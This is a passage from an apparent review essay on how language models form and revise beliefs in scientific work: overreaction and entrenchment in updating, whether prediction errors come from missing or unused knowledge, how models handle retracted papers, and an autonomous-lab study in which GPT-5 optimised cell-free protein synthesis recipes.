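To find out how much of an update was justified, the researchers took cases with similar starting beliefs and compared how often the hypothesis was true after a large update and after one close to zero. They summarised the comparison as a slope, β, which is 1 if updates are the right size on average and 0.5 if they are twice as large as they should be. Because the comparison holds the starting belief roughly constant, an overconfident prior is much less of a problem here than in the martingale test.

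Every model had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning. With that β, when the model raised a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, it should have raised it only to about 0.54. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had values between 0.13 and 0.89. Ibis0, a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to give accurate probabilities, had a β of 0.89 and was the only model whose β was statistically compatible with 1. This suggests that overreaction depends at least partly on training.

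These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A model's stated probability varies from one answer to the next, and this random variation lowers β. Random variation can't be the only cause of the low values, because another version of Ibis0 outputs a probability with no randomness and still had a β of 0.41. The calculation also leaves out every case in which the probability didn't change, which was 68% of cases for one model. A model whose probability stays the same after most results but changes sharply after a few would therefore count as overreacting.

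On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. But large individual updates didn't always produce a large overall change. After all the results, Claude Opus 5's probabilities had moved only about 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, equivalent to going from 0.5 to 0.58. Qwen3 without reasoning moved three times as far, but its probabilities were the least accurate of any model's.

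### Order and relevance

The order in which a model sees the same results shouldn't affect its final belief. Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result at different positions in a list of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear order effect. Claude Opus 5 gave the result about 0.3 decibans more weight when it came later, which shifts a belief near 0.5 by less than two percentage points. The largest effect, 1 deciban in favour of the first position, occurred in the version of Ibis0 with no randomness. That version also made the most accurate forecasts overall, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee consistent updating.

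Another test paired a supporting result with an artificial mirror image of it. Together, the two should change a model's belief by the sum of their separate effects. The actual change differed from that sum by 0.3 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6 for Claude Opus 5. For Qwen3 without reasoning, it differed by 7.5 decibans, which is more than the change from a probability of 0.5 to 0.8 (about 6 decibans).

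Models also disagreed with experts about which results matter most. Bioinformaticians had ranked the types of evidence for each kind of hypothesis. For a drug's effect on a gene in one cell line, they ranked results for the same drug in another cell line highest, followed by results for other drugs that work the same way. All the models gave the second type too little weight, and most, especially Claude Opus 5, gave too much to summaries of a drug's effect across the whole genome. For human genetics, the models preferred results about the same genetic variant and a different trait to results about the same trait and another variant in the gene. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ranking could be wrong in such cases.

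### Reasoning without new results

The opposite problem, entrenchment, appears when a model reasons at length without receiving new data. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduced the slope test that Akke and colleagues later adapted. He, Shirado and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A judge model estimated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning.

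When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. Oddly, the three exceptions all came from a prompt that told the model to stick to its initial view. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper reviews and 0.10 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.10, the next update of a model that starts at 0.8 will on average be 0.05 higher than that of a model that starts at 0.3. The difference is small for one step but can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Forecasts were also less accurate in setups where the slope was further from zero.

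Debate seemed to help in one subject, forecasting. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecast, none of the 18 setups showed significant entrenchment. In debates over paper reviews, 11 of 18 still did.

He et al. did not correct for errors in measuring beliefs, but such errors push the slope down, so they can't have produced the positive values. A different kind of error might have, because people often begin an argument cautiously and end it firmly, and language models imitate this. If the judge scores a hedged opening as 0.6 and a firm ending as 0.8, the belief will appear to strengthen even if it never changed. Two human raters mostly agreed with the judge, but they could have interpreted the hedges the same way.

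Both findings can hold because they describe different situations. He and colleagues studied what happens while a model reasons about information it already has, and they say they did not test its response to new external evidence. Akke and colleagues compared beliefs before and after new measurements. In one campaign, a model could easily change its view too much when results arrive and then become more convinced of the new view as it keeps reasoning. The two effects may share a cause, because models seem to give a lot of weight to whatever is already in the conversation, and without new data that is mostly their own earlier reasoning.

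### When a wrong expectation survives

In some studies, models clearly revised their initial beliefs when given new evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that had to record a probability for each hypothesis before and after testing it. The hypotheses it eventually accepted and those it rejected had started with largely similar probabilities, so its first guess didn't determine the outcome. However, the agent interpreted its own evidence, so we can't tell from the record whether its final verdicts were correct.

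In other cases, models kept their original answer. Zhang and Li's agents often kept their answer about a single-cell dataset even when the evidence was reversed, usually without mentioning a conflict. A biologist who distrusted the data would probably have said so. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent running a simulation of atoms that mistook a folder for a file, blamed the resulting trouble on the heating rate, and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors. This example was hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this.

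How the evidence was presented may explain part of the difference. In the optimisation campaigns, the prompt included a table with the measured value for each tested design. Zhang and Li's agents had to find the relevant pattern in a data file, and an agent that expects a certain answer can easily miss a pattern that contradicts it.

Models also need contrary results to correct a wrong prior, and their own choices of experiment determine which results they get. The models' preference for tryptophan in the enzyme weakened after they tested it, but GPT-5.4 tested CgMe-PPh too rarely to learn much about it. A model that overreacts to good results and stays close to tested designs will keep using a fairly good option such as X-Phos, so a wrong prior can last for a whole campaign even though the model responds strongly to every result it gets.

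## Do models lack the knowledge, or fail to use it?

A language model can make a wrong prediction because it never learned a fact or because it learned the fact but didn't recognize it as relevant. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers have tried to find out by adding background facts, hints or experimental results to the prompt and checking which additions improve the answers.

### Restating what the model already knows

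Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked 15 models to predict the results of experiments from papers published after March 2025, which the models presumably hadn't read. The models got 14% to 26% of the 405 questions right, and human experts about 20%. For each question, an expert who had read the paper also listed background facts that should help with the prediction, many of them from earlier studies. The models answered under five conditions:

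- *No background.* The prompt contains only the experimental setup, the measurements taken and the question.
- *Expert background.* The prompt also includes all the facts on the expert's list.
- *Unknown facts only.* The researchers turned each fact into a question and removed the facts that the model could already supply. The remaining list therefore differs from model to model.
- *Own background.* The model writes down what it considers relevant, then makes its prediction.
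- *Expert and own background.* The prompt includes both.

The table shows averages calculated from the published scores of 14 models. It leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest.

| Background in the prompt | Average accuracy | Models that did better than with no background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | – |
| All the expert's facts | 23.0% | 14 of 14 |
| Only the facts the model did not know | 20.5% | 8 of 14 |
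| The model's own background | 19.4% | 6 of 14 |
| The expert's facts and the model's own | 21.7% | 13 of 14 |

The expert's facts raised accuracy by about 3 points, although every model already knew more than 70% of them. The unknown facts alone produced about a fifth of this gain, so missing knowledge was not the whole problem. Since the unknown facts made up less than 30% of the lists, a fact seems to have helped about as much whether or not the model already knew it.

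These differences are small. A gain of 0.6 points is two or three questions out of 405. The researchers report no variation between runs for the last three conditions, which suggests they ran each only once. With no background, a model's accuracy typically varied by about a point from run to run. The 3-point gain is more reliable because all 14 models improved.

Sehwag and colleagues suggest that restating a known fact makes it more prominent and clarifies what the question means. But the experts chose the facts after reading the results, so the gain may also come from a selection that someone planning the experiment wouldn't have had. One question was how white-faced capuchin monkeys compare with brown capuchins in social tolerance and puzzle solving. According to the background facts, brown capuchins and their close relatives tolerate one another well and use tools, while white-faced capuchins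 are less known for using tools. The correct answer is that white-faced capuchins do worse on both. A model might have already known the background facts and still benefited from learning which ones an expert considered relevant.

Other lists of background facts could hardly have helped. For a question about which of three copper catalysts breaks down hydrogen peroxide fastest at two temperatures, the facts are about the growing interest in cleaner rocket propellants and their lower costs. The 3-point average therefore includes both questions where the facts point towards the answer and questions where they are useless, so it may understate how much well-chosen facts would help.

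Human experts gained less, going from 20.25% to 20.99%, or three more correct answers. They may already have been using what they knew. They may also have stuck to their first answers, since they answered each question both before and after seeing the facts. In one published example, a participant gave the same number with almost identical reasoning both times.

### Background that models write for themselves

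If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, asking it to write down some background first might help. On average it didn't, though the models differed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.5 points from background it wrote itself, more than half its gain from the expert's background, while o3-mini lost 4.9 points.

The last condition is better evidence that a model's own background can mislead it. The models already had all the expert's facts, yet adding their own text lowered the score of 12 of the 14 models, by 1.2 points on average. The text may have contained false statements, or true ones that drew attention to the wrong part of the experiment. A model that already expected a particular result might also have written down only the facts that supported it. All three would lower accuracy, so we can't tell from the scores which happened.

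The researchers also had a model classify the errors in the wrong answers. On average, about 80% of wrong answers contained a factual error or misused the information in the question, and about 87% contained a flaw in reasoning. At least two thirds therefore contained both, so most wrong answers can't be assigned to a single cause. About 44% of wrong answers showed "false certainty", meaning high confidence in a wrong prediction.

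Even when given the expert's facts, the models got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Missing background therefore explains only a small part of their errors, as far as these lists can measure it. Many of the results may be hard to predict without running the experiment.

### One-sentence hints

Laboratory work requires choosing what to do next as well as predicting results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested such choices with 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They published it through Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce similar tasks for partners.

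Each task stops where the laboratory had to make a decision. An AI agent receives the records that existed at that point, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and must commit to a next step. The researchers grade its answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other agents met between 18% and 30%. Each agent attempted each task once.

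The agents were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

No agent met 182 of the 406 criteria, which raises the possibility that some criteria were unreasonable. To check this, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each prompt. The sentence pointed to evidence already in the records without stating the answer. They then ran GPT-6 Astra once more on each task, and it got all five decisions right. Its overall scores on the tasks changed as follows:

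| Decision | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Which two experiments to run next in a drug study | 20% | 75% |
| How to judge a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Which RNA transcripts may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| How to weigh evidence on DNA motifs (short recurring sequences) across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| How to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

In the drug study, the laboratory had treated cells with four compounds that kill them. One compound caused by far the strongest early activity in genes controlled by NF-κB, a protein that responds to stress and infection. The records contained no test of whether NF-κB was helping to kill the cells or had merely become active at the same time. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this, but ranked it second. With the added sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from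 a bystander," GPT-6 Astra met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4.

The sequencing task involved Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments. The records included graphs of fragment sizes for different amounts of enzyme and reaction times. With one setting, the most common size was 210 base pairs (the unit of DNA length) and there were few long fragments. With another, the most common size was 238 base pairs, but many fragments were much longer, some over 1,000, because the enzyme had not cut all the DNA properly. The laboratory chose the first setting, but all five agents chose the second. When given a hint to judge each graph by its "whole size distribution", GPT-6 Astra agreed with the laboratory. Its score rose by only 5 points, so the rest of its answer hardly improved.

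Luck is unlikely to explain all five reversals. Even with a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt, GPT-6 Astra would get all five right only about 3% of the time. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, as did the experts who chose the background facts. A hint that points to the right evidence also rules out much of the wrong evidence.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the hints add no biology and that the models already have the knowledge. This is convincing for the drug study, because most agents had already designed the right experiment. It is less clear for the sequencing task, because looking at the whole distribution and not just the peak is part of what a trainee learns about such graphs. GPT-6 Astra could apply this rule once it was in the prompt, but that doesn't show that the model already had that knowledge.

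The sample is also very small, with one model and one run per hint, on decisions picked because every agent had failed them, so we can't estimate from it how many of the other failures a hint would fix. Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since its tasks are worth more if they are fair but current agents do badly on them.

Like the agents in the drug study, GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as worth exploring without choosing it. The sentence Akke and colleagues added to encourage exploration had no significant effect, perhaps because such general advice doesn't specify which option to explore. However, the two studies used different models and tasks.

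### Putting the result in the prompt

Giving a model an experimental result should remove any gap in its knowledge of that result. Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, tested this with claims from materials science, each paired with a relevant paper. One claim is that adding a little germanium to a certain superconductor raises the temperature at which it starts to superconduct from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. According to the paired paper, the temperature does not increase.

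A language model extracted up to ten descriptions of experiments and up to five outcomes from each paper. Five models then judged whether each claim was feasible, with different parts of this evidence in the prompt. To see how the models handled incomplete evidence, the researchers sometimes showed them only a random half of it. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| Model | Claim only | Half the descriptions | All the descriptions | Half the outcomes | All the outcomes |
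|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 69% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 68% | 66% |

Descriptions of experiments without their outcomes lowered the accuracy of every model except GPT-5.1, and providing half the descriptions lowered accuracy more than providing all of them. Mohammadi and colleagues think the models rely too much on how similar a claim and an experiment are in topic, and give too much weight to whatever fragment of evidence they are shown.

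A second dataset contains only claims that published work supports, so "feasible" is always the right answer. Here, descriptions of relevant experiments raised the accuracy of the four models they had hurt on the first dataset. GPT-4o, for example, went from 79% to 98%. GPT-5.1, which they hadn't hurt, stayed at 84%. The simplest explanation is that the descriptions made the four models more likely to accept a claim, whether or not it was true.

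This tendency might come from the training text, if most of the experiments described there worked. But a model could also infer that an experiment would be included in the prompt only if it supported the claim, or it could tend to agree. Any of these three causes would produce the same scores.

Giving models the outcomes was safer than giving them descriptions, but it didn't help much on the materials claims. With all the outcomes in the prompt, three models improved by 1 to 4 points and two got worse by 1 or 2, which is within the usual variation between runs. Adding the descriptions as well gave no further improvement. Other scores were mixed. A score that averages performance on feasible and infeasible claims rose for four of the five models, but the correlation between the models' answers and the correct ones fell for all five.

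Surprisingly, the models still got about a third of the claims wrong when they had the outcomes. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this well, unless the extracted outcomes left out the result that mattered. The models may have failed to use the evidence, but their scores were suspiciously close together, ranging from 64% to 66% with all the outcomes, compared with 60% to 68% without evidence. This could be because the models mostly followed the outcomes, which either didn't settle the remaining claims or pointed to a different answer from the official one. The published examples from a manual check of the extracted evidence look mostly faithful to the papers, so the reason remains unclear.

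### Misreading the data

In the tests above, models received most of their evidence as text. In a laboratory, the evidence often starts as an image or an instrument reading, which a model can misread even if it knows the relevant biology. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, 100 routine laboratory tasks that test how well agents interpret raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that figures in scientific papers may be less ambiguous than everyday results, because researchers select them for publication. The tasks come from real experiments and include photographs of bacterial colonies and of gels that separate molecules by size, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article.

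The agents' mistake with the DNA fragments could be a misreading of this kind. They may have overlooked the long fragments in the graph, or seen them and considered them unimportant. In the replayed optimisation campaigns, the model receives each yield as a number in a table, so misreading raw data can't explain GPT-5.4's avoidance of CgMe-PPh.

### What the published tests can attribute

Each published test is better at detecting some causes than others, and most leave at least one alternative open.

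| Test | Cause it supports | Another explanation for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Restating facts the model knows (Sehwag and colleagues) | Unused knowledge | The expert's selection reveals what matters |
| Supplying only unknown facts (Sehwag and colleagues) | A small knowledge gap | Variation between runs |
| Adding a one-sentence hint (Reilly and colleagues) | Unused knowledge | The hint supplies a missing rule of thumb |
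| Supplying descriptions without outcomes (Mohammadi and colleagues) | A distorted expectation that experiments succeed | A tendency to agree, or a guess about why the description is there |
| Disguising the chemistry (Akke and colleagues) | Training-data distortion | Correct knowledge applied to the wrong reaction |
| Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes (Igoe and colleagues) | Overconfidence or underconfidence | A wrong assumption about how many hypotheses are true |
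| Retrieving more papers (Sun and Guo) | Publication bias in the retrieved papers | A poor method of combining evidence |

Knowledge gaps and training-data distortion are especially hard to separate, because one can lead to the other. A model with no information about an obscure ligand will probably choose one that its training data describes favorably. Both explanations therefore predict that GPT-5.4 will recommend X-Phos. Hiding the ligands' names helps distinguish them. If the model merely lacked information about CgMe-PPh, it should choose that ligand about as often with the names hidden as with them shown, but GPT-5.4 chose it far more often when they were hidden. A knowledge gap alone can't explain this, so something the model associated with the names or descriptions must have pushed it away from the better ligand.

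Supplying a fact has a similar weakness. If the answer improves, the model may have lacked the fact or failed to recall it. Sehwag and colleagues' comparison is informative because they checked separately whether the model knew the fact. But a question about a fact tells the model which topic to think about, so a model can pass this check and still be unable to recall the fact when given only a description of an experiment.

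Models can be overconfident when their knowledge is missing or distorted. Calibration tests can detect this overconfidence, but they don't show why a prediction was wrong. In the prediction study, giving models the expert's facts raised their accuracy but left their confidence ratings roughly the same, so the ratings apparently didn't depend much on whether the models had been given those facts.

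The clearest case of models failing to use evidence comes from the artificial organisms that Gogleva and colleagues created, where missed or biased publications could not explain the failure. When a signal was at fault, the models usually ran the experiment that could identify the problem but almost never diagnosed it correctly.

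## When a model and a published result disagree, which is right?

The tests so far mostly treat the published result as the correct answer. This is usually safe for a complete dataset, because one team measured all the options with the same equipment and the model has to choose among those options. A result from an ordinary paper is less reliable, so a model that contradicts it could be right. The result may be a fluke, may hold only for one strain of cells or one instrument, or may come from a paper that the journal has retracted.

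### Repeating experiments from cancer biology

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. eLife, which published the project, had reviewers examine the detailed plans for each paper, and laboratory work could begin only after the reviewers accepted those plans. This made it harder for the team to adjust its methods to suit the outcome.

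The team completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. Missing information was one obstacle. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for just 4 of the 193 experiments.

The completed experiments covered 158 effects, which Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compared with the original reports. In 136 cases the original paper had reported a positive effect, such as a treatment slowing the growth of a tumour. The median size of these effects was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original papers. How many replications succeeded depends on the criterion. These are the figures for positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers:

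| Criterion | Replications that met it |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 80 of 101 (79%) |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| At least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) |
| Significant when combined with the original result | 60 of 97 (62%) |
| At least three of five yes-or-no criteria | 39 of 97 (40%) |

Chance alone would put half of the replications in the original direction, so the 79% that matched is less impressive than it looks. The 43% that were significant is more informative, because about 87% should have been if the replications had been statistically consistent with the original results. Original findings of no effect did better, with 12 of 15 meeting at least three criteria, which brings the overall success rate to 46%.

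A model that predicted a much smaller effect than one of these papers reported would therefore usually have been closer to the replication. But a failed replication doesn't prove the original was wrong, because the effect may occur only under narrower conditions than the original team realised, or the replication may have gone wrong. These were high-impact papers from a single field, and the team completed only a quarter of the planned experiments, so we can't apply the 46% to reaction yields.

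Two drug companies had earlier reported even lower success rates, 25% at Bayer and 11% at Amgen. (Chauhan gives Amgen's result as 11 of 53 studies, which would be 21%, and has probably mistaken the percentage for a count.)

### How much a disagreement should count

Which side to believe depends on how reliable each one is. Suppose a published yes-or-no result has a probability *r* of being right, a model answers such questions correctly with probability *m*, and their errors are unrelated. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the paper is

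$$\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m)+(1-r)m}.$$

If 90% of papers are right and the model is right 70% of the time, the paper is right in 79% of their disagreements. If only 45% of papers are right, that falls to 26%. A model that guesses at random is right half the time, so its disagreement isn't evidence either way, and the paper's chance of being right stays at 45%.

An accuracy of 70% is slightly high, since the models that Mohammadi and colleagues tested judged 60% to 68% of materials claims correctly without evidence. The assumption that models and papers err independently is also doubtful, because models learn from the literature they disagree with. The calculation mainly shows that the same disagreement can suggest that the model is wrong in one field and that the paper is wrong in another.

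### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for several reasons, some of which do not affect the findings. A paper retracted for duplicate publication or for lacking proper patient consent may still report a correct result. Fraud or a serious mistake removes the paper's support for its claim, although the claim could still be true.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, produced the 6,510 quality assessments that Chauhan cites, none of which mentioned a retraction. They also extracted 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true. The model agreed at least partly in about two thirds of its answers and called the claim false in only 1%. It endorsed at least one claim known to be wrong, about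 the earliest species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious on some health topics, and consistently cast doubt on three claims about COVID-19.

These answers don't show whether the model lacked information about the retractions or had it and failed to use it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted well before the models' training ended, and asked whether each had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of them as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%.

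All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match, so the models had evidently retained something about these cases from their training text. For other papers, the models often answered that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, so they may have relied only on that text. A model can also react to a retraction notice in its prompt. In the earlier study, two records accidentally contained the notice in place of the abstract, and GPT-4o mini gave them average quality scores of 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4, while most papers scored above 3.

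In Thelwall's test, when the models read the full text of intact papers and gave a clear answer, they wrongly reported a retraction only about 0.1% of the time. False alarms were much more common in a test by Metze and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of references that included 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt. Boldt's reputation probably influenced their answers, much as a ligand's fame may influence a recommendation.

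Internet access does not reliably stop models from using retracted papers without warning. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers, while three tools marketed for research did so for none. In Yao, Gu and colleagues' *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 46. The questions were worded to lead to those papers, so the model's fault was failing to warn about the retractions, not using the papers. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check for retractions more often.

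A model can agree with a published paper and still be wrong. A benchmark that takes its answers from papers without checking for retractions will count some of these errors as correct.

A model's criticism of a paper isn't strong evidence either. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether intact papers contained "clear errors" in their methods, they said yes for most papers in every journal, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97%. He checked a few of the claimed errors by hand and found that some claims were wrong and others trivial.

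### GPT-5 against a published recipe

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a model had departed from the best published result and improved on it. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes work on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, lysate (the contents of broken-up cells) and other ingredients. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston made and measured them. The test protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness shows how much of the protein it has produced.

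The goal was to lower the cost per gram of protein. The benchmark was a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory, which Olsen and colleagues published as a preprint in August 2025. The recipe produced 2.39 grams of protein per litre at $698 per gram.

The work had six rounds, numbered from Step 0:

| Round | What was new | Recipes tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Only what GPT-5 already knew | 7,502 | Some recipes made protein |
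| Step 1 | Results from Step 0 | 1,656 | Lower cost per litre, similar yield |
| Step 2 | More results and some new ingredients | 3,586 | Lower cost and higher yield than before |
| Step 3 | Internet, a computer, the preprint, more detailed data, and better DNA and lysate | 3,211 | A jump in both cost and yield |
| Step 4 | More results | 4,244 | Lower cost and higher yield |
| Step 5 | More results and a new way of selecting designs | 7,809 | Similar cost, a jump in yield |

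The first round comes closest to testing GPT-5's prior. Its designs worked, and in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI's Joy Jiao recalls that both teams found it somewhat surprising to get any protein at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes these designs as usable but not yet optimal. Smith and colleagues first report recipes that beat the benchmark in Step 3, the fourth round, so GPT-5's initial knowledge was apparently enough to make the protein but not to match the best published recipe.

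The cheapest recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the benchmark, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more. The whole project tested more than 36,000 recipes on over 580 plates in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says all of these were tested in the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in those rounds.

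### The same recipe in different containers

Less oxygen reaches the mixture in the tiny wells of the robot-run 384-well plates than in a small tube, so the researchers retested promising recipes in plates with 96 larger wells and in 2-millilitre tubes. The table gives the yields in grams per litre for the benchmark and three of the best new recipes.

| Recipe | Tubes | 96-well plates | 384-well plates |
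|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.39 | – | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest new recipe | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Most balanced new recipe | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Best in 96-well plates | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

The first two new recipes are equally good in tubes, but one yields more than twice as much as the other in either kind of plate. The plate measurements are noisy (the 0.72 has a standard deviation of 0.38), but the effect of the container is much larger than the noise. At 0.25 grams per litre, the benchmark would cost roughly $6,700 per gram instead of $698. A model that predicted a low yield for the benchmark recipe in a 384-well plate would be right, but it would seem to contradict the published yield of 2.39 if nobody mentioned the container.

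The comparison with the benchmark has a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues took the benchmark yields from Olsen and colleagues' publication instead of running both recipes side by side, so some of the 27% could come from differences between the laboratories, such as lysate quality.

### What the people contributed

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty as saying that people chose the problem, the objective and the limits on the experiments. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' instructions and prepared the ingredients. Early in the project, repeated measurements of the same recipe often varied by more than 40%, so the staff changed some stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed and improved the DNA and the lysate. They also ran the tube tests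 by hand, and those tests produced the headline figures of $422 and 3.04 grams per litre.

People probably also chose the amounts of lysate and DNA, which account for much of the saving. The cost per gram is the cost per litre divided by the yield. The benchmark mixture cost $1,676 per litre, and the new one cost about $422 × 3.04 = $1,283, or 23% less. The higher yield accounts for the rest of the 40% reduction in cost per gram. The cost of ingredients other than lysate and DNA fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If that $26 refers to the cheapest recipe, using less lysate and DNA saved about $330 of the $393 per litre. Smith and colleagues describe the amounts of both as standard across their reactions, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. It still deserves credit for finding mixtures that gave a high yield with those amounts.

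### Prior knowledge, feedback or reading?

The largest improvement came in Step 3, when the researchers changed several things at once. GPT-5 received the preprint, internet access, data analysis tools and more detailed results, while Ginkgo supplied better DNA and lysate. The researchers also stopped using another model's scores to select designs. To isolate the preprint's effect, they would have had to run the round with and without it, with everything else unchanged. Buntz reports that Jewett told *Nature* the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own and that it is hard to know how much his laboratory's work helped.

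In the earlier rounds, Step 1 achieved lower costs than Step 0 although it tested less than a quarter as many recipes, so the improvement wasn't just due to having more chances to find a good one. GPT-5 had no access to the preprint at that point, so it most likely improved by learning from results, though the changes to the stock solutions during Step 0 could also have helped.

The best evidence that GPT-5 had useful prior knowledge is a suggestion it made before it saw the preprint. It proposed replacing nucleoside triphosphates with cheaper monophosphates, a change that was central to the savings Jewett's laboratory had achieved. The preprint was almost certainly not in the training text, because it appeared only six days before OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 had already seen thousands of results, but none could have shown that monophosphates worked, because they were not yet among the available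 ingredients. The idea most likely came from older biochemistry in the training text.

Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a statistical optimiser or a human expert on the same budget, so we can't tell from the study how much better GPT-5 was than other ways of choosing recipes. The researchers are all current or former employees of the two companies, and Ginkgo sells the robots.

The search also used only one protein. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on twelve others, standard gels showed six of them, and a different test detected nine. In Buntz's *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (2026), Shetty says "you get what you optimize for" and expects that other proteins would need further rounds. According to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, has since been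 planning a contest involving a variety of proteins between a leading scientist and OpenAI's newest models.

### Exploration and error

GPT-5's recipes differed from the best published one but did not contradict it. Olsen and colleagues had reported their recipe's yield in a certain kind of tube, and proposing another recipe does not dispute that measurement. Trying a different recipe is exploration, which can be worthwhile even when it fails. For example, GPT-5 had suggested polyphosphates as a cheap energy source for the reaction. The researchers tested one, sodium hexametaphosphate, and it did not increase the yield. GPT-5's later summary of the results included this finding.

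Before calling a model's prediction an error, we need to check that its conditions match those of the published experiment and that the measurement is reliable. Predicting that the published recipe yields almost nothing in the same tubes with the same materials would have been an error. The conditions also match in the ligand case. A claim by GPT-5.4 that X-Phos gives the highest yield in that reaction is wrong, but a proposal only to test X-Phos first may be exploratory.

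A design can also result from a mistake rather than a belief about biochemistry. In one of the 480 plates, a bug in GPT-5's unit conversion filled the wells with only glucose and ribose, and they produced no protein. Software checked every design before the robots ran it, but this one passed because the robots could physically make it.
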